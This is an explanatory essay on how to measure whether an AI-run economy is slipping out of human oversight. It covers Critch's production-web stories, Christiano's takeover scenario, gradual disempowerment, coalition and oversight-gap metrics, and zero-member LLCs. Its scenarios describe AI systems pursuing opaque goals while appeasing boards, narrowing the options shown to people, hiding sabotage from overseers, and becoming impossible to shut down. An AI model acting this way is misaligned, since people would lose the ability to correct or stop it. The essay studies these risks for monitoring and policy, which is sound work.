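# Early-warning indicators of an automated economy escaping human oversight

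## How an automated economy could slip out of human control

Early-warning indicators of an automated economy are quantities, such as the share of output that comes from firms without human managers, whose changes could show that people are losing control of the economy to AI systems. In the scenario behind them, people lose control gradually, without any machine seizing power or anyone planning a catastrophe. Businesses hand decisions to AI because it makes them faster and cheaper. These businesses deal more and more with one another, and after some years nobody can follow what they do or make them stop.

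An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, selling or signing up for services, without a person directing each step. An automated firm is a business whose AI systems make its decisions, including major ones, even if the company register lists a person as its owner or director. Oversight is people's ability to understand what a system is doing and to change or stop it. AI agents already work for hours or days at a time with login credentials and internet access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) that more autonomy "means less oversight".

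The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, such a loss can involve one system or many, and can be accidental or intentional. The economic scenario involves many systems and no intention.

### From the ascended economy to the production web

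The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an early version of this scenario in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor may want to improve the world, its workers need wages, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a parent uses one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. He then imagines that the company replaces the inventor with an optimization algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business-running software. An algorithm-run fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials to other companies of the same kind. Each step is profitable. The resulting "ascended economy" shows all the outward signs of growth but serves no human purpose.

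Alexander was not sure that an automated economy could slip out of human control. The first companies sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every supply chain ought to end in a human customer and every chain of ownership in a human investor. He saw two ways this could fail. Two companies might accidentally form a closed loop, in which one turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and they trade forever although nobody else wants either product. Or small errors might add up across a hundred layers of suppliers between a mine and a consumer, each supplying something slightly different from what the next one needs, until the mine no longer helps produce anything a person wants. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy had time to form.

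*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote with David Krueger, describes the danger as a loss of bargaining power. People can influence companies that need to trade with them, but a machine economy able to sustain and expand itself without people would not need that trade.

Critch turned this into a story, "the production web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, competing technology companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can run their staff directly and even settle conflicts between them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes up to the chief executive, and firms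 that hold back lose ground to those that adopt it.

The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals, and a small economy grows among them. It includes companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, plus a new kind of precision manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies need nothing from any company outside the group. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

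The firms then stop using human-run banks, which slow their deals, and switch to purely digital currencies. This removes the paper trail, so regulators who audit the firms learn little. The legal case against the firms is also weak, because they sell people many cheap goods and antitrust law focuses on consumer welfare.

By now the firms' own boards are worried and cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. The software's real goals lie in a large, opaque set of parameters left over from its early training. By the time people are certain that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too widespread, too well defended and too essential to daily life to shut down. Humans go extinct as farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

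Critch told several versions of a story in which an automated economy slips out of human control. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, nobody leaves the banks, which automate themselves. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom until the stricter ones loosen theirs. In the fastest version, self-governing software organizations that trade in a digital currency go from launch to factories that build factories in little more than a year. Critch meant to show that the outcome is the same despite these differences. He compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps heading there whoever is in front and even if one person wanders off for a moment. Competition to produce similarly keeps the economy heading toward the same outcome.

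This complicates the choice of indicators. A measure of money leaving the banking system would detect the first version but miss the one in which the banks automate. An indicator tied to a single step of the story is therefore weaker than one tied to what all the versions share, which is that automated firms come to supply one another and people can no longer check them.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, retells the production web story and separates two pressures in it. Firms automate internally to move faster, and they prefer automated partners because those deals close sooner. The preference for automated partners makes the process reinforce itself, since it steers trade away from any firm that still waits for people. At the end of this version, humanity can still choose when and how to switch the production web off, but even in the best case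 the shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

In a later retelling in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the management software hires people through gig platforms until robots are good enough, and sends instructions to their phones about which boxes to move and by what route. Employment figures could then look healthy long after people had stopped making any decisions.

### Factories that mostly supply factories

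In April 2021, a post by Critch prompted Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), to publish a similar story he had already written. It adds a description of what people would notice during the change.

In one scenario, AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Automated funds pay for new plants based on audits that AI has written. Investors are afraid of missing out, and no one knows whether the boom is a bubble, but anyone can see the solar farms going up. At first people still understand what the automated businesses are doing. Later they can judge only by results, such as whether the product sells and the account balance rises. By then the automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, and new industrial centers grow in thinly populated places, producing goods that are several steps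 away from any human use.

Human chief executives remain in their posts, but they mostly decide how to delegate to AI. They can talk as if they understood the business because AI assistants supply their talking points, so a regulator who interviewed one would hear fluent answers but learn very little about who was in charge.

For much of the story, people could still halt everything and leave the factories idle while experts worked out what was going on. No country does so, because a country that stopped alone would fall behind militarily. Oversight, as used here, therefore requires both a working off switch and somebody in a position to use it. The story ends when the sensors and audits that people rely on no longer reflect reality.

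Christiano guessed that the passage from a slightly strange world to one of runaway change would take between 3 and 30 years. He centered his story on about three, which felt a bit fast to him. The story was not his forecast, since he expected alignment to be easier, society less competent and the outcome better. Three years is a short time for official statistics, because an annual figure published a year late would give only two or perhaps three readings in that period. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, made a related point that if AI's economic impact doubles every year, it does not take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. Ten doublings are enough, since they multiply a quantity by 1,024.

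### Why institutions might stop serving people

Most companies and governments today more or less serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that they do so partly because they depend on people. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and regulating, but also without trying, because neither can function without their participation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and pay for labor around 60%, so a firm that ignored what people want would soon lack customers, and one that treated them badly enough would lack staff. Governments similarly need taxpayers, administrators and soldiers.

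If AI replaces workers, people's influence over the economy and the state weakens together. Wages stop being the main source of household income, so consumers have less influence. Strikes have no force against an employer that can use machines instead. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. These losses also reinforce one another, because companies that gain economic power can use it to shape policy and public opinion, which gains them more.

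Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, from an absolute one, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food in a rich economy. The relative loss is harder to detect because GDP rises throughout. Economists describe a similar outcome in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a possible "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity surges while human control declines, and name forces that could prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which focuses on national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe people becoming passengers in an autonomous economy through many small decisions that each saved time or money, and losing the skills they would need to take charge again.

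The evidence for the argument is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to how states historically extended schooling and political rights as they came to need educated workers and willing soldiers. But nobody has observed a modern economy that could do without nearly all of its people, so we can only judge how far and how fast its institutions would drift.

### Would an aligned firm still serve its owners?

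Christiano disputed Critch's account of the production web in the comments under the post, asking where exactly the harm comes from. He argued that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but would still pay its shareholders the proceeds. If they were running short of food or oxygen, the firm would use its resources to secure them. An aligned chief executive that saw disaster coming would explain the danger to the board. If none of this happens, Christiano concluded, the AI in the story was badly misaligned from the start, and that misalignment is the problem to work on.

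Critch replied that by then the board has already told its automated chief executive to act without asking. At first the board corrects the software's course at regular check-ins. These slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, perhaps despite a warning from the software that its decisions will now fit the board's wishes less well. Every board would like all boards to keep the check-ins, but a board that kept them alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. Critch called this a failure of bargaining and mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle to a deal. He also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property, because a system can be very nearly aligned and still have small shortfalls that compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

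Christiano was not persuaded. He considered software that keeps a board content from day to day, while drifting further from what the board really wants, a central example of misalignment. He also thought that competition puts human values at only a slight disadvantage. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of income and spends the rest, while everyone else reinvests 99%, that owner's share of the world falls by about half as the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is smaller, about a third. Another commenter added that the governments of a few large powers could force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would tell them in time that they needed one.

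*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives some support to Critch's argument about bargaining. In its model, each firm chooses how much of its workforce to replace, and every firm knows that laid-off workers are lost customers. The firms still automate too much, because automating is profitable for each one whatever the others do. The same incentive causes any voluntary agreement among them to fail. The model deals with lost wages rather than oversight, but it shows that competing firms can continue toward a harm they all foresee.

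Critch has since become more pessimistic. In the 2021 exchange he gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of technology in a race that ends in extinction. By October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave about a 35% chance of extinction from an early loss of control over AI, and a further 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to a non-human economy that can sustain itself. These are one researcher's personal estimates, and the 2021 and 2024 figures cover slightly different outcomes.

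Christiano seems right that an AI that foresees its owners' deaths and carries on is not serving them, whatever permission they gave it. But Critch's mechanism can start without such an AI. It requires that boards, for sound commercial reasons, stop checking, and that the AI's alignment is a little less reliable than they think. Alignment methods are still imperfect, so anyone monitoring the economy has to allow for this possibility.

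What is worth measuring also depends on how this dispute is resolved. If Critch is right, competition tends to strip away oversight as automation spreads, so the spread of automation is itself a warning sign. On Christiano's view, an economy could automate almost completely and remain in human hands, so a rising count of automated firms would be evidence of technological change and little else. In his 2023 talk, Christiano expected AI systems to do most of the monitoring of other AI systems even in futures that go well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly holds that dependence on AI or a temporary handover is not disempowerment, which requires that people permanently lose any realistic means of regaining their influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and holds that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI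 systems at all.

Both men would be alarmed by automation that people can no longer correct. One reader of the exchange suspected that they differed mainly over whether a small team could still do a check-in in a couple of days, or whether it would come to take a large part of the effort that went into training the system. Unfortunately, automation is much easier to measure than people's ability to correct it, because automation shows up in payrolls, invoices and electricity bills, while the ability to correct it can be seen only when somebody tries.

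If events followed these stories, an observer could expect to see the following:

- Firms with no human decision-makers produce a growing share of output.
- Mines, factories and power plants sell more to other automated firms and less to people.
- AI agents strike more of the deals on both sides, through payment systems that people do not run.
- Data centers and robots multiply, and their use of energy grows quickly.
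- Boards and executives spend less time on each major decision and lean on AI to explain it.
- Auditors and regulators get records that they cannot follow.
- Output and living standards keep rising through most of it.

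## What an indicator of lost oversight has to measure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) proposes a short list of statistics to collect, including AI's share of GDP. National accounts divide most income between labor and capital, so when an AI system takes over an employee's work, its earnings are counted as capital income, along with the returns on buildings and trucks. Counting AI separately would show how much of the economy runs on it. The other economic measures on the list relate more directly to control: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people.

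The political indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose include the complexity of legislation, a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. The same measure could apply to contracts or company accounts. They also want analysts to track AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power.

Such measures are difficult to calibrate because there is no economy whose degree of human control is already known to check them against. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open the research question of how to tell AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

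### Heavy use of AI can leave people in charge

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that many proposed measures treat all use of AI alike, whether it gives people more power or takes power away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any control that matters, and many would be glad of the help.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI was generating half of the new code at Google by early 2026. Engineers at a company with that figure might decide what a program should do, test it thoroughly and throw out what fails. But the figure would be the same if they no longer knew how their program worked and could not repair it without the AI.

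The post offers several signs that measure control more directly. People have less power over a system whose behavior they cannot predict. An artist who can carry out a particular vision has more power than one who types prompts and picks from the results. People may report a loss of control. They may also be rubber-stamping, which means approving decisions without a review that could have led to a refusal. A tester can expose this by sending them cases they ought to reject, though a commenter added that such tests mostly catch the failures a tester expects. An overseer may also notice a fault and do nothing for fear of legal liability, or the organization may respond too slowly.

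Another possibility is to use formal definitions of power, which roughly measure how many different goals somebody could achieve. But a person given a remote control for the universe, with no explanation of the buttons, has not gained much. One reader similarly pointed out that a programming language can produce any sound wave, yet it does not give a composer the same power as a piano, which suits human hands and ears. The reader expected that designers might increasingly build software for AI systems instead of people. If business software lost its human-readable screens, that would itself be a sign of weakening oversight.

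Self-reports are probably the least reliable of these signs. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organization RAND, writes in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that he expects a loss of agency to feel like convenience or even relief. He also feels that AI has increased his own agency in many ways, since he can now build apps and simulations. The same person could gain agency in some ways and lose it in others, and a questionnaire might record only the gain.

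Any measure of control has to specify whose control it measures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as relative to a person or group and to a level. A supermarket manager who no longer chooses what to order has lost control of her shelves. The chain that employs her may control its stock better than before, and the public's control over its food supply may not have changed. A survey of store managers would detect the manager's loss but give no information about the chain's control or the public's.

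### Counting who can decide

A more direct approach is to work out which groups could settle a decision if their members agreed. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) does this with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a group decision.

In that theory, a coalition is any group of members. It is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if it would stop being decisive once any one of them left. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. Only the ten groups of three are minimal, because a larger group would still have a majority after losing one member.

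Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and the composition of minimal coalitions (how many humans and AI systems belong to each). If AI systems take over the five-member board one seat at a time, the ten minimal coalitions divide as follows.

| AI members | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
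|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, every minimal coalition still contains a human, so the AI systems need at least one human vote to pass anything. The three humans can also outvote them. With three AI members, one minimal coalition contains no human, and the two remaining people can no longer pass anything by themselves. The third seat therefore matters much more than the second, although a count of AI directors rises by one each time. The size of the minimal coalitions alone would not show the change either, because it stays at three.

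The voting rule matters too. If a five-seat board needs four votes to pass a decision, AI systems cannot act alone until they hold four seats, but humans lose that ability once AI systems hold two. The three remaining people can block new proposals but cannot on their own cancel an arrangement that is already running. Oversight includes the ability to stop a system, so an analyst should count the all-human coalitions that can pass a decision as well as the all-AI ones.

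The model has three pathways by which people lose their say:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in the decision, as when a board hands all purchasing to software.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems join the group that decides, as they do in the table.
- **AI agenda control:** people keep their votes, but AI systems shape the options that reach them.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the most subtle of these. If an AI system studies forty possible factory sites and shows the board only three, it has ruled out the other thirty-seven, and the directors may never learn what they were.

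In the model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, so no group can decide anything without every member of that coalition. Such a coalition can exist without AI. A founder who holds most of a company's voting shares is a coalition of one on every question that a majority of the shares can settle. Before treating the condition as a warning, an analyst would need to know whether the coalition contains any people and whether the pattern extends well beyond one company.

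According to Boudreaux, people might be unable to leave the end state because the AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organizations would be expensive and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do the work. They also want organizations to track coalitions over many years, because no single step looks alarming. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

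A serious weakness of the coalition metrics is that they do not account for advice. Suppose that all five directors are human but each consults the same AI adviser and votes as it suggests. The board still has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human, but in effect the only minimal coalition is the AI adviser alone. Agenda control does not quite describe this case, since the directors may see every option and still defer. Boudreaux guards against this habit by setting out his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

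Finding out whether directors defer requires observing their behavior. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. But the override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose that 1% of an adviser's recommendations are bad and that a board makes 50 major decisions a year. Even a board that caught every bad recommendation would have about a 60% chance of overriding nothing in a given year (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). A board that never read its papers would also override nothing. The careful board would need about 300 decisions, or six years, to have a 95% chance of at least one override. Planting bad recommendations would give an answer sooner.

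### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues study companies that use AI to develop more AI, where people may already be struggling to check the work. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people achieve. The need, which they call oversight demand, grows when AI systems make more errors, produce more work, or make decisions with larger consequences. Oversight capacity comes from expertise, staff and monitoring tools. A company can have capacity and not use it, because oversight takes time and money or because nobody bothers.

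In a hypothetical purchasing department, software proposes 200 contracts a week that need a human check. The staff could check 150, but they have other work and check only 60, which leaves a gap of 140. A year later, the software proposes 1,000 such contracts a week. Better tools let the staff check up to 500, and they check 300. They now do five times as much checking, yet the gap has grown to 700. If the software had instead become so reliable that only 50 of the 1,000 contracts needed a human check, staff who checked those 50 would have closed the gap while doing less checking than in the first year.

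In practice, nobody can state the demand exactly. Chan and colleagues study changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much safety is worth a given delay or cost. The gap is therefore more useful as a guide to what to watch than as a number to calculate.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and AI systems leave detailed logs that an auditor can read. Companies can also monitor AI agents continuously, in a way human employees would not accept. But a company may cut the researchers who did the checking, and those who stay may lose the close knowledge of the code they need to find errors.

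Some economic theory supports this concern about lost skills. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) models how people learn when AI agents can help them. In the model, people make less effort to learn for themselves, and shared knowledge erodes because it grows out of individual learning. According to the MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but with very accurate AI the harm outweighs the benefit, and there can be a tipping point. If companies behave in the same way, those with the most reliable AI could lose the most oversight capacity. The model does not test this on real companies.

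Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies. The last column of this table adds a possible equivalent for other kinds of firm.

| Metric for AI companies | What it helps to track | Equivalent in another firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | How much AI could automate | Tests on the firm's own tasks, such as negotiating a supply contract |
| Trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | The same trials on the firm's tasks |
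| Exercises in which an AI system follows orders to sabotage work | Oversight capacity | The same exercises, with false invoices or payments |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | Oversight demand | Results from the AI's developer |
| Computing power needed for a given test score | Speed of AI progress | Little use |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Extent of automation, capacity | The same surveys |
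| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Demand, achieved oversight | Surveys on acquisitions, closures and large loans |
| How researchers spend their time | Achieved oversight | Hours that staff spend checking AI's work |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | The oversight gap | Faulty contracts, orders and accounts |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real work | Oversight demand | The same, where the firm keeps logs |
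| Number of researchers and their performance | Capacity, achieved oversight | Number of staff qualified to check AI's work |
| How the company divides its computing power | Extent of automation | Little use in most firms |
| Computing's share of research spending | Extent of automation | AI's share of operating costs |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Oversight demand | Spending limits and signing authority |

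Permission lists look easiest to transfer. Firms already set spending limits for employees, and they have to set one for any AI agent they give a payment account. A regulator could ask firms for the largest sum their software may commit without human approval, and track whether it rises. Chan and colleagues warn that written permissions may not match practice, because managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests with little review.

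The survey on high-stakes decisions would also carry over well, and it comes close to measuring the fraction of corporate decisions made by AI, which Kulveit and colleagues want to track. Respondents report whether AI generated the options, provided the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They also describe any oversight of the AI. The answers about options could show where AI controls the agenda, and those about recommendations could show some of the deference that a count of coalitions misses. A company could include the survey in the approval process for each decision. But respondents may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and companies will be reluctant to reveal how they make strategic choices.

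Records of defects come closest to measuring the gap. A company would take a random sample of its AI's work and record what kind of human review each item received, any faults found afterward, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If the level of review stays the same and faults become more common, oversight demand has probably risen. The method suits code, and it should suit payments, because people mostly agree on what counts as a mistake in both. It suits business strategy much less well, because it can take years to see that an acquisition was a mistake, and even then directors may disagree about why it failed.

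Time records can show that staff spent ten hours checking AI's work, but not how hard they were thinking. Headcount may mislead for a long time. Chan and colleagues point out that it could hold steady or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable while some tasks still depend on them. Computing's share of spending can rise simply because chips cost more.

Most of these metrics are more useful together. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work increase, there is much more reason for concern than if either happens alone.

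AI companies are also easier to watch than most companies. There are few large ones, and they have engineers who can build monitoring tools. California requires the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A wholesaler that rents an AI agent to do its buying may have nobody on staff who could build monitoring tools or interpret their results.

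### Four questions for every indicator

An indicator can be assessed by its observability and its specificity. Observability is how well outsiders can measure it, which depends on whether anyone records the quantity and who does, how soon outsiders learn the figure, and how easily someone could fake it. Specificity is how well the indicator avoids false alarms when people are automating work but remain in control.

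Much of the best information, such as override logs and permission lists, normally stays inside the company, while governments see payrolls and tax returns. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can estimate a few other metrics, such as headcount, from public sources.

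Reporting delays matter more the faster a quantity grows. If it doubles every six months, a figure published a year late shows a quarter of the current level, and one published 18 months late shows an eighth. A leading indicator changes early enough before an event for people to act on the warning. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened. AI test scores may be leading indicators, but they give only a rough idea of what companies will automate and when. And if a single human task is holding back an otherwise automated process, automating that task may speed up the whole process dramatically but barely change the metrics.

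Companies might understate how much they have automated for fear that governments will intervene, and AI systems that subvert their work may hide the subversion from the people who count such incidents. Under Goodhart's law, a measure also becomes unreliable once rewards or penalties give people a reason to manipulate it. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, but an organization could satisfy such a rule by appointing people who always vote as the software advises. Electricity use is probably harder to fake than a survey answer, but it is also weaker evidence of who is in charge.

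Specificity is especially important because automation is common and a complete loss of control is presumably still rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 highly automated firms have escaped human oversight, and that an indicator flags nine of them. If it also flags 20% of the 990 firms that people still control, it produces 207 alarms, only about 4% of them genuine. If it flags just 1% of those firms, it produces about 19 alarms, nearly half of them genuine. A simple measure of AI use would flag all 1,000 firms.

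## The share of output from firms with no human decision-makers

The most literal measure of an automated economy is the share of its output that comes from firms in which no person makes the major decisions. This share is the value added of those firms divided by gross domestic product (GDP), which is roughly the value added of the whole economy. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Adding up sales instead would count the same steel three times, at the mill, the car factory and the dealer.

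To calculate this share, a statistician first has to define which decisions are major. A workable list might include buying or selling a business, borrowing above a set amount, opening or closing a site, and changing what the firm sells. The statistician then has to find out who made those decisions in each firm, and total the value added by the firms where no person did.

An all-or-nothing rule, which counts a firm's output only when AI makes every major decision, misses partial automation. If AI makes nine of the ten major decisions at a firm with $50 million of value added, the firm adds nothing to the total until AI takes over the tenth, when it adds the full $50 million. Weighting each firm's value added by the fraction of major decisions that AI makes would count $45 million before that last step and $50 million after it. The weighted measure gives an earlier warning, but it requires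 a record of every major decision, which few outsiders could obtain.

### One economy, three answers

Imagine a small country with a GDP of $1,000 million and five kinds of firm.

| Kind of firm | Value added ($ million) | Has employees | Who makes the major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary companies | 700 | Yes | People |
| Self-employed people, such as plumbers and translators | 60 | No | People |
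| Online businesses that software runs alone | 10 | No | AI |
| Warehouses and shops whose staff work for an AI manager | 30 | Yes | AI |
| Companies where a director signs whatever the AI proposes | 200 | Yes | AI, with a human signature |

Counting firms with no employees gives a share of 7%, but six-sevenths of that comes from self-employed people such as plumbers, who make their own decisions. The rest comes from the online businesses. The count also leaves out the warehouses, because they have staff.

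Firms in which no human approves the major decisions, namely the online businesses and the warehouses, produce 4% of output. Companies where a director signs whatever the AI proposes produce another 20%. These also meet the definition above because the director isn't making the decisions, so the total share is 24%.

Now suppose the country passes a law requiring a human to approve every major decision. The online businesses and the warehouses each hire somebody to sign. The 4% falls to zero, but AI still makes the decisions behind 24% of output. A government that watched only the first figure would conclude that its law had worked.

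The companies with a compliant director matter most because most automated output would probably come from them. Unlike a new business run by software, which has to find its first customer, an established manufacturer already has customers, factories and credit. It can become an automated firm simply because its directors stop examining what they approve. Critch's production web grows in much the same way, as boards check in with their software less and less often.

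Firms with no human decision-makers are hard to identify because their payroll, directors' names and tax returns can all look the same as they did when people ran them. Owners have good reasons to keep a human signature, since banks, insurers and courts want a person they can hold responsible. A director who signs everything may be approving decisions without reading them, or may have read everything and agreed with it. The time directors spend on each approval gives some indication of which is true.

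### What official records miss

Company registers don't reliably show which firms have no human decision-makers. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every director of a corporation to be human. But the person named may decide nothing. Nominee directors, who lend their names to companies that others run, were common long before AI.

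Public records show even less about limited liability companies (LLCs), a flexible form popular with small American businesses. Someone who forms an LLC in Delaware does not have to name its owners or managers in the public filing.

Statistics on businesses without employees come closer to capturing the online firms in the invented economy. Using tax records, the US Census Bureau counts around 30 million businesses that have receipts but no paid staff. Most are self-employed people. Others are companies that exist mainly on paper, such as an LLC that holds a single rental building while its parent's staff do the work. A poster shop run by software would look the same in this data as a person selling posters. The figures also come out more than two years after the year they cover.

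Surveys of firms' AI use are much quicker. The U.S. Census Bureau runs the main American one, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, every two weeks. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 14, 2025 to May 3, 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months.

These percentages depend heavily on the wording of the question. From September 2023 through October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). An accountant who drafted emails with a chatbot might have answered no to the old question but would have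 to answer yes to the new one.

According to the Federal Reserve, about 9% of firms in early 2025 expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and roughly that share were. The rate under the new question wording is roughly twice as high. Dror Poleg, who charts the series on his website, marks the rewording as a break in the data and warns against reading the whole jump as growth. An indicator of automated firms would be at least as sensitive to wording, because "major decision" is vaguer than "business function".

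*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms employed 32% of workers, because large companies are more likely to use AI. In information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large firms used it.

The survey has two serious gaps as a tool for finding automated firms. It measures whether a firm uses AI at all, so a company that uses it to translate menus counts the same as one that lets it choose acquisitions. It also covers only businesses with employees, so it would exclude a firm run entirely by software and drop one that dismissed its last worker. Even if the Census Bureau extended the survey to such firms, it would have to rely on an AI system's answers.

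Ownership registers could in principle fill part of this gap, because they are meant to identify the people behind a company. In Britain, companies must report anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes or otherwise has significant control. A company can report that it has no such person, but this doesn't show that no humans run it, since a company owned equally by five people could truthfully report the same thing.

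The United States has largely given up on such a register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was going to require most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and even they need not name owners who are US persons (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

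The lack of an ownership register makes it harder to find companies without people, though perhaps not by as much as it seems. A register could have exposed a company that no person owned or controlled, but a company whose human owner had stopped paying attention would have looked normal in it.

### Can a company exist without any people?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued for more than a decade that American law already allows firms with no human decision-makers. Bayern's *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) starts from the point that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. The software still could not own a building or sign a lease, because the law does not treat it as a person, but an LLC can do both.

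Bayern's method relies on the operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how an LLC works. A founder, whom the law calls a member, creates an LLC and adopts an agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software determines. The founder then transfers some assets to the company and withdraws. This leaves an LLC with no members, which the software can use to own property, make contracts and sue without a legislature having to grant rights to software.

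One objection is that a model law many states have followed dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. The founder could answer that most rules in LLC law are defaults, which an operating agreement can change. It is less certain that a court would let an agreement change this one.

Other critics expect judges to find a way to stop such companies even if the statutes allow them. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) lists several versions of this objection: that his reading goes too far beyond legal experience, that courts will fear a robot takeover, and that law exists to promote human rights. He rejects all of them as descriptions of how the law works. One critic suggested that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting his premises. That is a reason to change the law, but it isn't evidence of what the law currently permits.

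Bayern's best argument, in my reading of the dispute's logic, would survive even a defeat in court.

If judges required at least one human member, that member could have a purely formal power to change the operating agreement, and a separate contract could forbid its use. Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never do. He adds that American states generally let a company's home state govern its internal affairs, so if one state allowed such companies, they could operate in the others.

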